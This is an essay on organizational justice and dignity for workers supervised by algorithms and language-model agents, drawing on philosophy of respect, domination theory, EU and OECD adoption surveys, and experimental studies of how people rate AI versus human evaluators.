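# Dignity and fair treatment when AI systems supervise human workers

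## Fair treatment at work, and how software came to supervise people

In many workplaces, software now does part of a supervisor's job. It assigns tasks, records how fast people finish them, scores the results and sends a warning when a score is too low. An AI supervisor is software that assigns, monitors or evaluates a person's work, or disciplines the person. This definition is wide enough to include both a delivery app that runs on fixed rules and a language-model agent that writes to staff.

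Psychologists were studying fair treatment by bosses long before software supervised workers. Their field, organizational justice, deals with what people perceive as fair at work, and it distinguishes four kinds of fairness.

Rosa picks orders in a warehouse, guided by a handset. A pallet collapses in her aisle and she spends fourteen minutes clearing it so other pickers can get past. The handset registers no scans in that time. At the end of the shift its screen reads "IDLE 14 MIN. STANDARD NOT MET. IMPROVE." The next morning her Saturday overtime shift is gone from the schedule. The handset has no reply button, and nobody tells her whether the message and the lost shift are connected.

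### Four ways to get it wrong

Nearly everything goes wrong for Rosa at once. We can see each fault separately by imagining the scene with all of them fixed, then putting them back one at a time.

Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome itself: the pay, the shift, the rating. Suppose the company records correctly that Rosa was clearing the aisle, a manager hears her out, and she gets a courteous and complete explanation. The explanation is that only scans count towards overtime, so she loses the shift anyway. She did useful work and paid for it. J. Stacy Adams, who developed equity theory in the 1960s, would have put her complaint as a ratio. People compare what they get out of a job, divided by what they put in, with the same ratio for a colleague:

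$$\frac{O_{\text{self}}}{I_{\text{self}}} \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{O_{\text{other}}}{I_{\text{other}}}$$

Rosa's inputs went up by fourteen minutes of heavy lifting and her outcome went down.

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process behind a decision. This time Rosa keeps her shift because the warehouse is short of people that Saturday, so the outcome is fine. But the log still doesn't distinguish clearing an aisle from standing about, and she still has no way to correct it. In experiments on legal disputes in the 1970s, Thibaut and Walker showed that people care about having a say in the process as well as about the verdict. Leventhal (1980) listed rules that a fair procedure should meet, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and a way to correct mistakes. Rosa's handset is consistent, but its record is inaccurate and she can't correct it.

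Suppose instead that Rosa was at fault. There was no pallet, and she was on her phone for fourteen minutes. The log is right, she had a chance to answer, and anyone else would have got the same warning. The company gives her the full reason, but displays it in capital letters on the big screen above the packing line, where forty colleagues can read it. This violates interpersonal justice, which means being treated with politeness, dignity and respect.

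In the last version, the message is warm and polite: "Hi Rosa, thanks for all your hard work! Your Saturday shift has been reassigned in line with your performance profile." Even if the shift rule is sensible and the data are correct, Rosa still doesn't know what she did, what a performance profile is, or how to get the shift back. The message is polite, but it fails to provide informational justice, which means an honest, timely and adequate explanation.

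The four faults need different repairs, and the wording is the cheapest to fix. A company that replaces the capitals with a friendly paragraph has dealt with interpersonal justice, at most. The log still omits what it omitted before, and the worker has still lost the shift. This matters more now than when every message to staff came from a template, because a language model can write any number of polite messages at almost no cost.

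### Where interactional justice came from

Until the mid-1980s, the field recognized two kinds of justice, in outcomes and in procedures. Bies and Moag (1986), in *Interactional Justice*, argued that people also judge, separately, how they are treated by the person carrying out the procedure. Drawing on job candidates' complaints about recruiters, they identified four expectations: that the recruiter be truthful, show respect, ask only proper questions and justify the decision. A candidate rejected under a sound procedure could still be rightly angry at a recruiter who had lied about the vacancy or asked about plans to marry.

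Two of those expectations concern manners and two concern information. Greenberg (1993) later proposed roughly the same division in *The Social Side of Fairness*, treating interpersonal and informational justice as distinct classes. The two together are still called interactional justice, which means how fairly a person is treated in dealings with whoever makes decisions about them.

Colquitt (2001), in *On the Dimensionality of Organizational Justice*, built a questionnaire to test whether people at work perceive four kinds of fairness, or only two or three with different labels. Seven of its twenty items cover procedures, four cover outcomes, four cover interpersonal treatment and five cover information. Respondents rate each item from 1 (to a small extent) to 5 (to a large extent). Colquitt tried it on roughly 300 university students, who rated the grading of a course, and on a similar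 number of employees at a car-parts manufacturer. A confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of items reproduces the correlations between them, showed that four factors fit better than any of the coarser groupings. The dimensions also predicted different things, such as how people rated their leader and whether they complied with rules.

For the interpersonal items, respondents rate whether the authority figure who carried out the procedure has been polite, has treated them with dignity and with respect, and has refrained from improper remarks. For the informational items, they rate whether the same person has been candid, explained the procedures thoroughly, given explanations that seemed reasonable, passed on details in good time, and seemed to fit communication to individual needs.

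Researchers usually average the items on each dimension, which can hide important differences. Suppose one worker gives the handset 5 for making no improper remarks and 2 on each of the other three interpersonal items, while a second worker gives 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both average 2.75, but the first worker's handset never insults anyone and never shows any regard for anyone, which is very common in machines. Anyone who uses the scale on an AI supervisor should therefore look at the items one by one, and should probably discount the item on improper remarks, since software with fixed messages gets full marks on it by default.

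A score shows how a group of workers perceives its treatment, so a manager can use it to compare two sites, or the same site before and after a new system goes in. It doesn't establish how the workers were actually treated. Workers who have only ever had bad supervisors may rate a mediocre one highly. Workers who received a smooth but false explanation will rate it as candid because they can't tell that it is false. The people with the worst experience may be missing from the sample because they lost their jobs before the survey. A low score on a fairness scale is also not quite the same as a report of mistreatment, which is why *Adding the "In" to Justice* (Colquitt et al., 2015) studied violations of justice rules separately from adherence to them.

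The items also refer to the authority as "he/she", and Colquitt had no reason to foresee that this would be a problem. When the authority is an app, a researcher has to decide whether workers should rate the app, the manager who relies on it or the company that bought it, and these ratings could easily differ. Rosa, for example, might think her team leader is decent but find the handset insulting.

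One of the items uses the word "dignity" and leaves respondents to decide what it means. The word has two senses that are easily confused. Inherent dignity is the worth a person has simply as a person. Nobody earns it, and an employer can ignore it but can't remove it. Contingent dignity is the standing that conditions and conduct at work can give or take away. Workers gain it when they are trusted with a task or have a say in how to do it, and lose it when they have to ask a machine for permission to use the toilet. The screen above the packing line fails to respect Rosa's inherent dignity but doesn't reduce it, while it does lower her standing among forty colleagues. Philosophers disagree about what grounds either kind of dignity and about whether software can respect or disrespect anybody, but we need both senses to describe what workers object to.

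### From the stopwatch to the language model

Software took over the tasks of supervision one at a time, starting with measurement. Frederick Taylor's followers were already timing factory workers with stopwatches before the First World War. By the 1980s computers could count an office worker's keystrokes and the length of each phone call, and in 1987 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a report on the practice, *The Electronic Supervisor*. The computer mostly counted, and a person read the counts and decided how to respond.

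A single ride-hailing app could offer a driver a trip, track the drive, collect the passenger's rating and cut off a driver whose average fell too low, all without a manager. Lee and colleagues (2015) interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers about this kind of supervision and named it algorithmic management in *Working with Machines*. The term is now used well beyond gig work. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it as the use of software, which may include AI, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. This definition covers even a spreadsheet macro that allots shifts or a tool that only makes suggestions.

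Software has also taken on more supervisory tasks. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe algorithms that allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures in conventional employment. They argue that such tools extend an employer's power beyond what older forms of supervision could sustain. That seems right in terms of capacity, since a human team leader cannot watch thirty pickers for a whole shift, but software can monitor them all through their handsets.

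Knowing which kind of AI supervisor is in use helps in judging whether workers are treated fairly, because different kinds tend to fail in different ways.

A rule-and-metric system, such as Rosa's handset, compares a measurement with a threshold that somebody chose in advance. Its logic usually fits in one sentence, so a company has little excuse for failing to explain it. Its weakness is that it can't account for anything it doesn't measure. A person also wrote every message beforehand, so if one is rude, the company chose that wording.

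A scoring model combines many inputs into an estimate and passes it to a human manager. In a call centre, a model might rate every recorded call and give the team leader a ranked list of agents, which the team leader uses to decide whom to coach and whom to warn. The worker still deals with a person, who may be more courteous than software, but the team leader has to justify a number that someone else's software produced. In the OECD's survey, Milanez and colleagues found that managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but also cited unclear accountability, logic that they could not easily follow and inadequate protection of workers' health.

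A language-model agent talks to staff directly. Unlike the handset, it can ask Rosa what happened during those fourteen minutes and, if it has the authority, restore her shift based on her answer, which is a gain in procedural justice. It can also write a warm, fluent and plausible reason that has nothing to do with why the shift disappeared. A human boss deciding how tactful and candid to be at least knows the grounds for the decision, whereas an agent may not if its text and its scheduling data come from separate systems. Such supervisors were hypothetical until recently, but Andon Market, among the first shops managed by a language model, already employs people.

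Workplaces combine these systems. A language model may give a worker the result of a scoring model that uses data from a handset, and if something goes wrong, the worker may have trouble finding out which part failed.

### How common it is

The most recent figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion survey for the European Commission, published in October 2026. It found that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed in the EU use AI or algorithmic management, and a further 21% plan to. The 42% figure covers more than AI supervision, and the most common use is customer service, which need not involve managing anyone.

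Performance monitoring is the figure that matters here, and accounts of it differ. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives it as 36% of the enterprises interviewed. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives it as 36% of the companies that use the tools. The second reading is very likely the correct one. Both accounts put customer service at 47% on the same base, and 47% of all firms can't be using for customer service something that only 42% of them use at all. On that reading, the share of all surveyed firms that monitor performance this way is about

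$$0.36 \times 0.42 \approx 0.15,$$

or 15%, and the share that use the tools for logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30% of users) is about 13%. These are counts of firms. They don't give the share of workers affected, and the survey left out the largest employers.

The OECD's survey suggests wider use, though it covered a different population and used a broad definition. The respondents were more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that firms in most of these countries already use such tools widely, but that software that evaluates workers was highly prevalent only in the United States. So a European worker under algorithmic management is more likely than an American one to have software that instructs or monitors workers but does not evaluate them.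 The managers were describing their own firms, so the survey again measures adoption by employers.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of a survey by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which covered more than 70,000 workers across all EU member states in 2024 and 2025. Algorithmic management, meaning digital systems that allocate tasks or assess performance automatically, affects about a quarter of EU workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. In the survey, 37% of workers said that their employer tracks their working hours, and 36% said that it records when they enter and leave. The estimate of a quarter of workers is compatible with the 15% figure for smaller firms, since large employers count for far more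 in a survey of workers. It may be an undercount, because workers can only report systems they know about.

How much these systems decide by themselves is harder to establish. In the Eurobarometer, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated, as EUbusiness reports. Nearly half of the companies (49%) did not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. If these answers are accurate, most AI systems that supervise workers in smaller European firms still only make recommendations to a human manager. But employers were describing their own practice, and "people take the decisions" is true both of a manager who investigates every low score and of one who approves the whole list without checking it. The survey does not distinguish between the two, although the difference would matter a great deal to Rosa.

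## Whether a machine can treat a worker with respect

A company has to decide what counts as treating workers respectfully before it can tell whether its AI supervisor does so. Philosophers and sociologists of work have given at least four answers, which would lead the company to build rather different systems.

Suppose Rosa's warehouse replaces the handset's messages with a language-model agent, which sends her this private message: "Hi Rosa. You came back from your break more than ten minutes late on 3, 9 and 17 March. The limit is five minutes, and three late returns in a month lead to a first written warning, which stays on your file for six months. If any of this is wrong, or there's something we should know, please reply here." The dates are right, Rosa knew the rule, and the agent applies it to everyone. No human has read the message or knows it was sent, and any reply goes to the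 same agent.

This warning avoids nearly all the old handset's faults. If something is still wrong with it, the cause can't be rudeness or bad data.

### Respect as an attitude

On one view, nobody has respected Rosa here, because the AI agent isn't someone who can respect her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) distinguishes respect as mere behaviour, as when drivers respect a speed limit, from respect as an attitude, which is what most philosophers mean by respect for persons. Someone who holds the attitude is typically a conscious, rational being who can recognize others, respond to them intentionally and answer for failing to. In one of the entry's examples, a teenager who disdains adults behaves respectfully towards a friend's parents in order to get the car. Even flawless behaviour of this kind isn't respect, because the teenager is only manipulating them. An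 agent that writes politely because of its training and instructions is no closer to respecting Rosa than the teenager is to respecting the parents, and perhaps further from it, since it may have no view of her at all.

In 1977, the American philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone's character or conduct, and people can earn or lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act, and letting that fact limit what one does. Everyone has an equal claim to it. A supervisor may fairly think less of Rosa for being late, but still owes her the same recognition respect as anyone else.

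Under the 1977 definition alone, a machine might be able to respect a worker, since software can give weight to facts about a person, at least in the sense that those facts change its output. Darwall's later book, *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), makes this harder to argue because it concerns the demands people address to one another. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, the private has a reason to obey that doesn't depend on push-ups doing any good, and would wrong the sergeant by ignoring it. Darwall argues that anyone who makes such a demand assumes that the other person can respond to reasons and has the standing to make demands in return. He considers this standing part of a person's dignity.

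The warning Rosa received has the form of such a demand. But if she replies that it is unfair, she can't hold the agent accountable for sending it. The agent has no job to lose and can't owe her an apology, even though it can generate one.

Axel Honneth, a German philosopher, starts instead from what recognition does for its recipient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, he argues that people gain self-confidence from loving relationships, self-respect from equal legal rights and self-esteem from a society that values their accomplishments. Theories of this kind usually require recognition to be mutual, drawing on Hegel's story of a master who gets no adequate recognition from a slave because the slave doesn't count as an independent judge. Software has never picked an order and has nothing at stake in whether Rosa does, so its praise seems to fail as recognition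 for a similar reason. Honneth also worries about social practices that lead people to see others merely as objects. An example could be a manager who used to give warnings face to face and now sees only a weekly count of them.

The main difficulty for the attitude view is that human managers often lack the attitude too. A team leader can read out a warning while thinking about something else. Rosa could reasonably complain if he got the facts wrong or refused to listen, but a complaint about his private thoughts would be odd. An employer can require certain conduct from its managers but cannot inspect their feelings. This objection is weaker against Darwall's argument than against the simpler appeal to sincerity, since even a distracted team leader can be held accountable for the warning.

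People who hold the attitude view can also accept that a machine could qualify. Some philosophers count any being that can act as a moral agent as a person, which could in principle include an artificial one. But there is no agreed test that an employer could run on an AI supervisor before buying it. Until there is one, people who hold this view will probably regard Rosa's warning as empty and blame the managers who left nobody accountable to her.

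### Respect as treatment

The encyclopedia's entry on recognition also describes an eighteenth-century lord who treats his maid as if she were invisible, as the norms of his time allow. He may intend no disrespect, and his contemporaries may think him a decent employer, but many people today would say he failed to respect her. If they are right, treatment can be disrespectful whatever the person responsible feels. This doesn't prove that treatment can be respectful without the right feelings, but it weakens the idea that respect depends entirely on them.

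Philosophers influenced by Kant describe respectful treatment mainly by what it rules out, such as using people merely as a means or humiliating them. Some add positive duties, such as trying to see the world from the other person's point of view. For a supervisor, this means giving reasons, considering workers' circumstances and not humiliating anyone. The questionnaires on interactional justice measure similar things.

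A machine can meet or fail this standard whatever it feels, because the employer acts through it. We already say that a law against torture expresses respect for persons and that slavery expressed the opposite, though neither a law nor an institution feels anything. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions don't humiliate people. The usual explanation of how institutions can humiliate people is that they express the attitudes of those who design or maintain them.

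This applies easily to the old handset, since somebody typed "STANDARD NOT MET". Nobody at the company chose the sentences in Rosa's new warning, but the company chose the agent, gave it instructions and the authority to warn people, and left it running. That seems enough to make the warning the company's own, much as a firm is responsible for a letter that a debt collector sends on its behalf. Philosophers disagree about whether a corporation can have attitudes. Philip Pettit argues that it can have intentions of its own, because its procedures have to keep its decisions coherent over time, while others see only the combined intentions of its members. On either view, Rosa can blame someone, whether the company itself or its members.

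The weak point of the treatment view is its requirement to weigh a worker's circumstances. "Respect" comes from the Latin *respicere*, to look back or look again, and a critic can object that nobody has looked at Rosa at all. If weighing her circumstances requires a mind that considers them, the view depends on an attitude after all.

People who think a machine can treat a worker with respect can offer a practical test of whether it considers her circumstances, by changing them and seeing whether the outcome changes. Suppose an AI agent gives Rosa a warning for being late, and she replies that she stayed with a colleague who had fainted. If the agent checks this and withdraws the warning, it has weighed her circumstances in every way that affects her record. If it would confirm the warning whatever she wrote, it hasn't, even if it thanks her for explaining. One good answer would prove little,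 so the company would need to try many cases, including some that the designers never thought of.

The warning therefore meets the standard's tests on reasons and humiliation, but the message alone doesn't show whether it meets the test on circumstances. A stricter version of the standard would also fault the agent for warning Rosa first and asking her afterwards. These tests don't show how workers experience such treatment. *AI Decision Making with Dignity* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) found that people generally rated human decision makers as more respectful than AI, though on some measures they rated a favourable AI decision above an unfavourable human one.

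### Dignity as a matter of power

Even if the agent passes every test of this kind, the company could cut the limit from five minutes to three tomorrow, and Rosa would get an equally polite warning for breaking the new rule. People who think dignity depends on conditions and power see this as the real problem, and one that a better message doesn't fix.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach to judge human development by what people are actually able to do and be. Management scholars have adapted it to workers under algorithmic management, whose relevant capabilities might include learning, making decisions and doing work they are proud of. In this framework, software is only a means. Whether workers can turn it into a real opportunity depends on "conversion factors", which can be personal, such as skill with data, social, such as discrimination,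 or environmental, such as the law. Workers then choose which of their opportunities to use.

Suppose the agent gives each picker a record of their own scans. Rosa finds an error in hers and uses it to win back a shift. A colleague who reads little English receives the same file, with the same courtesy, but cannot use it. On the capability approach, the company has given the two workers very different opportunities.

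The approach covers both senses of dignity. Everyone has a claim to basic opportunities because of their inherent worth, and people gain contingent dignity by using those opportunities. The approach also allows for software that helps workers, for instance by letting them choose their own hours. But an app that times its bonuses and prompts to keep workers on the job interferes with that choice, often without their noticing.

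The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the argument in political terms in *Private Government* (2017), where she describes most American workplaces as dictatorships run by bosses who are largely unaccountable to the people they govern. "They don't merely govern workers; they dominate them," she writes (quoted in Maden 2026). According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she estimates that a quarter of employees already understand that they are in this position, and that another 55% are one oppressive decision away from finding out. If she is right, the main effect of a courteous AI supervisor might be that workers take longer to realize they are dominated.

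Anderson's case is partly historical. *When the Market Was “Left”*, the first of the two lectures behind her book, describes workshops before the Industrial Revolution, where masters worked beside their journeymen and so couldn't impose a pace or conditions they wouldn't accept themselves. Factories weakened this check, because employers no longer did the same work and leading executives might not even be in the same building. A team leader on a warehouse floor at least works in the same cold and noise as the workers, while software does none of the work whose pace it sets.

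In IPPR's interview *How employers rule our lives*, Anderson accepts that modern production can hardly avoid some hierarchy, but she objects to arbitrary power that isn't accountable to the people under it.

Reviewing her book, Singer, in a *Book Review* (2017) for the London School of Economics, wondered whether the gig economy might need new concepts. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, propose one. They belong to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are free when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. On their definition, one party dominates another exactly when it is able to interfere with the other's choices and the other has no control over that interference. Interference includes attaching a penalty to an option:

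$$\{X,\ Y,\ Z\} \longrightarrow \{X,\ Y,\ Z^{-}\}$$

Suppose Rosa can return from her break on time (*X*), skip it (*Y*) or return late (*Z*). The company's rule replaces *Z* with returning late and getting a mark on her file. She can still return late, but the company has changed her options, and on this definition even a slight penalty counts. The domination is algorithmic if an algorithm directly determines, in whole or in part, how the power operates, without a person having to interpret or decide anything in between. If Rosa has no control over the rule or the penalty, her warning fits the definition.

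Muldoon and Raekstad hold that the owners and managers, rather than the software, dominate the workers. They think this would remain true even if the software needed no human help, because the owners and managers chose to install it and keep it in use. But they also think the software makes the domination worse. It allows more frequent interference than a human manager could sustain, and it leaves fewer managers in contact with workers, which reduces the chances for the small compromises a human supervisor might make.

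They also have little faith in companies' promises to do better, because such promises haven't worked in other major industries with low-paid workers and conflict with the firms' interests. A company that uses its power kindly, as in the polite warning, still has that power. They propose worker-owned platforms instead, such as CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, where members can decide together what delivery time is acceptable. If Rosa and her colleagues had voted for the five-minute limit and could vote to change it, the same message from the same software might not dominate her at all.

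Kindness may even make workers less willing to resist poor treatment. Honneth has written about recognition that works as ideology, and the encyclopedia's example is a maid whose household recognizes her for being dutiful. Honneth sees some good in this because it strengthens her sense of worth, while others regret that it weakens her will to resist. An AI supervisor that warmly thanks warehouse pickers for skipping their breaks would raise the same disagreement.

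Power can't be the whole standard, though. A co-operative could vote to display Rosa's lateness on the big screen above the packing line. She would have had as much control over the decision as anyone else, and it would still humiliate her. Muldoon and Raekstad's definition is also of limited help to a warehouse choosing between two agents, because it implies that almost any ordinary employer dominates its workers. They allow for degrees of domination but offer no scale for measuring them.

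Other researchers question how much of the control comes from the software. Ferrari and Graham (2021) argue that algorithmic power is only ever partial, because platform workers manipulate, subvert and disrupt it. Drawing on five years of research in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, van Doorn (2024) argues in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* that a focus on algorithmic management misses much about how platform power works, and that we should look at how gig workers manage risk. These findings should make us cautious about describing software as all-powerful, but they do little to answer the complaint about arbitrary power, since a worker who has to trick an app to get a tolerable shift doesn't control the app.

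### Compared with a human boss

All three views judge the agent against a standard of good supervision, but Rosa's actual alternative might be a team leader who shouts, gives the overtime to friends and forgets what he agreed last week. Green European Journal's *Gigification* quotes Shaf Hussain, a food courier in London, who says that the gig economy offers no rights or protection and that the companies control couriers like him. He still doubts that he could go back to working for someone. "I've not got any human boss on me," he says.

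In *Dignity at Work* (2001), the American sociologist Randy Hodson assembled unusually broad evidence on what bad bosses do. He drew on 84 book-length studies by researchers who had each observed a workplace for at least six months, and coded them into 108 comparable cases. By dignity he meant roughly the ability to build a sense of one's own worth and to have other people's respect. *Dignity at Work, Working with Dignity* (Smith, 2016) lists the four challenges to dignity that Hodson identified: abuse by management, overwork, limits on autonomy, and the contradictions of employee involvement, where a firm asks workers for more commitment and then may take advantage of it.

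In this research, abusive workplaces also tend to be chaotic. *The Dynamics of Dignity at Work* (Thompson and Newsome, 2016) summarizes findings by Hodson and his collaborators that both problems are more likely where management has unilateral control over production, and that chronic mismanagement also sets workers against each other through gossip and backbiting.

Hodson's findings support an argument for software supervisors, though his book wasn't about them. The agent doesn't lose its temper or bear a grudge, and it gives the team leader's cousin the same warning as anyone else for the same lateness. Someone who has worked for a bully might well prefer Rosa's warning, perhaps because no human has seen it.

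Thompson and Newsome think management can attack workers' dignity even without a bully. They object that Hodson's framework implies normal, rational management is unlikely to do so, and their own research in Britain suggests otherwise. They interviewed managers and held focus groups with workers at three food factories and three supermarket distribution centres. In one distribution centre, pickers in the chilled section wore forearm scanners that allocated tasks and tracked them, and they dreaded getting a shift there. In another, workers had lost their tea and cigarette breaks, which made the pick rate dominate their work even more. A woman on a factory line took travel-sickness tablets because of the motion. When the researchers asked pickers how they felt at the end of the day, they answered "free". Management had chosen the focus group participants, so these accounts probably don't exaggerate.

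None of these conditions required a bully, and some came from systems that worked as intended. An AI supervisor could plausibly reduce personal abuse but worsen overwork and the loss of autonomy, because it can enforce a pick rate more thoroughly than any team leader. Thompson and Newsome also trace much of the pressure to the supermarkets' demands on price and delivery, which a supervisor, human or AI, could not change by treating workers kindly.

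Favouritism can also return through the data. Muldoon and Raekstad point out that ride-hailing apps reward and punish drivers according to passengers' ratings. These drivers depend on the moods of many customers rather than those of one boss. A machine can apply the same rule to everyone and still treat workers unfairly if the rule or the data behind it is flawed.

### Where the views disagree, and what they share

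Suppose a manager now approves Rosa's warning without reading it. This hardly helps on any of the four views, since it gives her at most the name of someone to complain to. The manager has still given her no thought, her treatment is the same, she has no more control over the rule, and the decision is no more consistent.

The attitude and treatment views differ when a manager does read the log, considers it and then tells Rosa about the warning in person, but brusquely and with little explanation. Someone who holds the attitude view may prefer this to the agent's message, because Rosa now faces a person who has thought about her and can answer for the decision. On the treatment view, the agent treated her better. Muldoon and Raekstad would ask whether she has any control over the outcome in either case, and someone starting from Hodson's evidence would ask how this manager usually behaves.

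More data won't settle this disagreement, because the views differ over what matters. An employer can still sensibly set a minimum standard for how the system treats workers, which somebody can check from the messages and from what happens when workers reply. That standard isn't enough, because a system can meet it while nobody answers personally for the warning and the worker has no say in the rule. The views are also closer than they appear. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, argues that anyone who takes recognition respect seriously has reason to adopt the republican concern with people's vulnerability to power, which would bring Darwall's position close to Muldoon and Raekstad's.

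At least two of the views support each of these requirements:

- A named person answers to the worker for what the system does. Darwall's account of accountability leads here, and so does the idea that the employer acts through the machine. Rosa's warning fails this.
- The worker can reply before a penalty takes effect, and the reply can change the outcome. This gives Rosa the standing that Darwall describes, gets her circumstances weighed, and provides a little of the control that Muldoon and Raekstad find missing. The agent does invite a reply, but only after issuing the warning.
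- The reasons are the real ones, with enough detail to dispute. The treatment view requires this directly. Muldoon and Raekstad count control over information among the powers by which bosses dominate workers, and without the reasons nobody could check that a supposedly consistent machine is consistent. The warning meets this one.
- Nobody humiliates the worker, in public or in private. All four views support this, and the warning meets it too.
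- Workers have some say over the standard that the machine enforces. The argument from power makes this central, and Hodson's evidence on autonomy supports it. The treatment view doesn't strictly require it, so an employer who adopts only that view could leave it out, and Rosa would still have no say in how long her break lasts.

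## How people judge treatment by a machine

Researchers can find out whether people in Rosa's position feel respected, even though philosophers may never agree on whether the agent that warned her can respect her. The usual experiment keeps a decision the same and changes only who supposedly made it. Half the participants might read that a manager turned them down for a training course, and the other half that an algorithm did. Everyone then rates how the decision maker treated them, often on Colquitt's items about politeness, dignity and respect.

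Researchers usually report the gap between the two groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{AI}} - M_{\text{human}}}{SD}$$

Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve and *d* is −0.8, about 79% of people with a human decision maker give a higher rating than the average person with an AI one.

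### The gap in respect

The fullest evidence on respect comes from *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024). Across four studies, 993 American participants rated how respectful and how unbiased an evaluation was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

The first study surveyed people who had interviewed for a job in the past year, with an AI interviewer or with a human over Zoom. The researchers excluded in-person interviews because a handshake might give the human an advantage. For the second study, they recruited people whose interview process had included both kinds of evaluator, and randomly assigned each person to describe and then rate one of the two.

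The other two studies used vignettes, or short imagined scenarios. In one, participants imagined that they, or an employee called Jason, had received a quarterly performance report at an investment bank, written by either an algorithm or the manager who supervised the work. The other was set at an insurance company, and the evaluator was either an AI or a senior vice-president who wasn't the employee's direct boss.

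| Study | People | Respect: AI | Respect: human | *d* | Unbiasedness: AI | Unbiasedness: human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent interviews | 197 | 3.91 | 4.61 | −0.85 | 3.88 | 4.39 | −0.63 |
| 2. Interviews with both | 195 | 3.80 | 4.30 | −0.61 | 3.68 | 3.96 | −0.32 |
| 3. Imagined review, own manager | 403 | 2.59 | 3.53 | −0.82 | 3.23 | 3.48 | −0.29 |
| 4. Imagined review, senior executive | 198 | 3.04 | 3.49 | −0.37 | 3.27 | 3.51 | −0.21 |

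People rated the AI as less respectful in every study. They also rated it as more biased, but that gap was always smaller, and in the fourth study it wasn't statistically significant. The AI interviewers still averaged 3.91 out of 5, so most of the people they interviewed probably felt fairly well treated. In the third study, the respect gap was about as large for people who imagined Jason's report (0.92 points) as for people who imagined their own (0.98). So Rosa's colleagues might also find it disrespectful when software warns her.

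The first study didn't assign interviews at random, so employers that use AI interviewers may differ from those that don't, and so may their applicants. Chun and colleagues write that more of the AI group received job offers, but their published correlations indicate the opposite. Their regression is more consistent with the correlations than with the written claim. People who got an offer felt more respected, and controlling for offers, pay and other differences shrinks the respect gap by over a fifth. Part of the gap was therefore probably due to disappointment at not getting the job, but most of it remains after these controls.

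The second study handles this better, since every participant had encountered both an AI and a human evaluator in the same process. But random assignment decided only which memory each participant described, so the AI and the human may still have done different jobs.

The gap in the fourth study is less than half the gap in the third. Chun and colleagues chose a distant executive because people who imagine a human manager may picture a supportive one they already know. The smaller gap suggests that this worry was reasonable and that people value a human evaluator partly for the relationship. The two studies also differed in the company described and the recruitment website, so the comparison is only suggestive.

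The researchers pooled all four studies and estimated the gap at −0.75 for respect and −0.35 for unbiasedness, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. They used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that each study estimates the same underlying gap. That assumption looks doubtful because the estimates for respect range from −0.37 to −0.85, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

### Is it really about bias?

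People may call an AI disrespectful because they think it is biased. To test this, Chun and colleagues predicted ratings of respect and bias from the type of evaluator, each time holding the other rating constant. If suspected bias explained the respect gap, the gap should disappear among people who perceived the same amount of bias.

It didn't disappear in any of the four studies. In the third, the published correlations imply that about 0.74 of the 0.94 points remain after controlling for unbiasedness.

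The reverse test came out very differently. Among people with the same kind of evaluator in the third study, each point less of respect went with about 0.52 points less of unbiasedness, again working from the published correlations. The AI group was 0.94 points lower on respect, so we would expect it to be about 0.49 points lower on unbiasedness. It was only 0.25 points lower, which puts the AI ahead of expectation:

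$$-0.25 - (0.52 \times -0.94) \approx +0.24$$

Among people who felt equally respected, those with an algorithm saw less bias than those with a manager. After controlling for respect, the other three studies found no significant difference in perceived unbiasedness.

This test is limited because the two ratings came from the same short questionnaire and were closely correlated (0.57 to 0.81), which makes them hard to separate. In the third study, the unbiasedness items were also much less consistent with one another than the respect items (a reliability of 0.68 against 0.96), and a noisy measure is a poor control. The difference in size between the two gaps is stronger evidence than the test. It suggests that a company could show through an audit that its AI supervisor treats every group alike and still have workers who feel disrespected.

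### Reduced to a number

Binns and colleagues (2018) took the title of their study of algorithmic decisions, *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, from one complaint. People wanted a "human touch" in decisions about them, according to the summary by Bankins and colleagues.

Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), explain the complaint in two steps. People believe that an algorithm reduces their work to numbers, dropping whatever won't fit (quantification), and then can't weigh those numbers against the circumstances (decontextualization). Rosa's shift becomes a scan rate, and the algorithm can't take the collapsed pallet into account. People conclude that the decision rests on incomplete information and that the process is therefore unfair, even if it removes a manager's prejudices.

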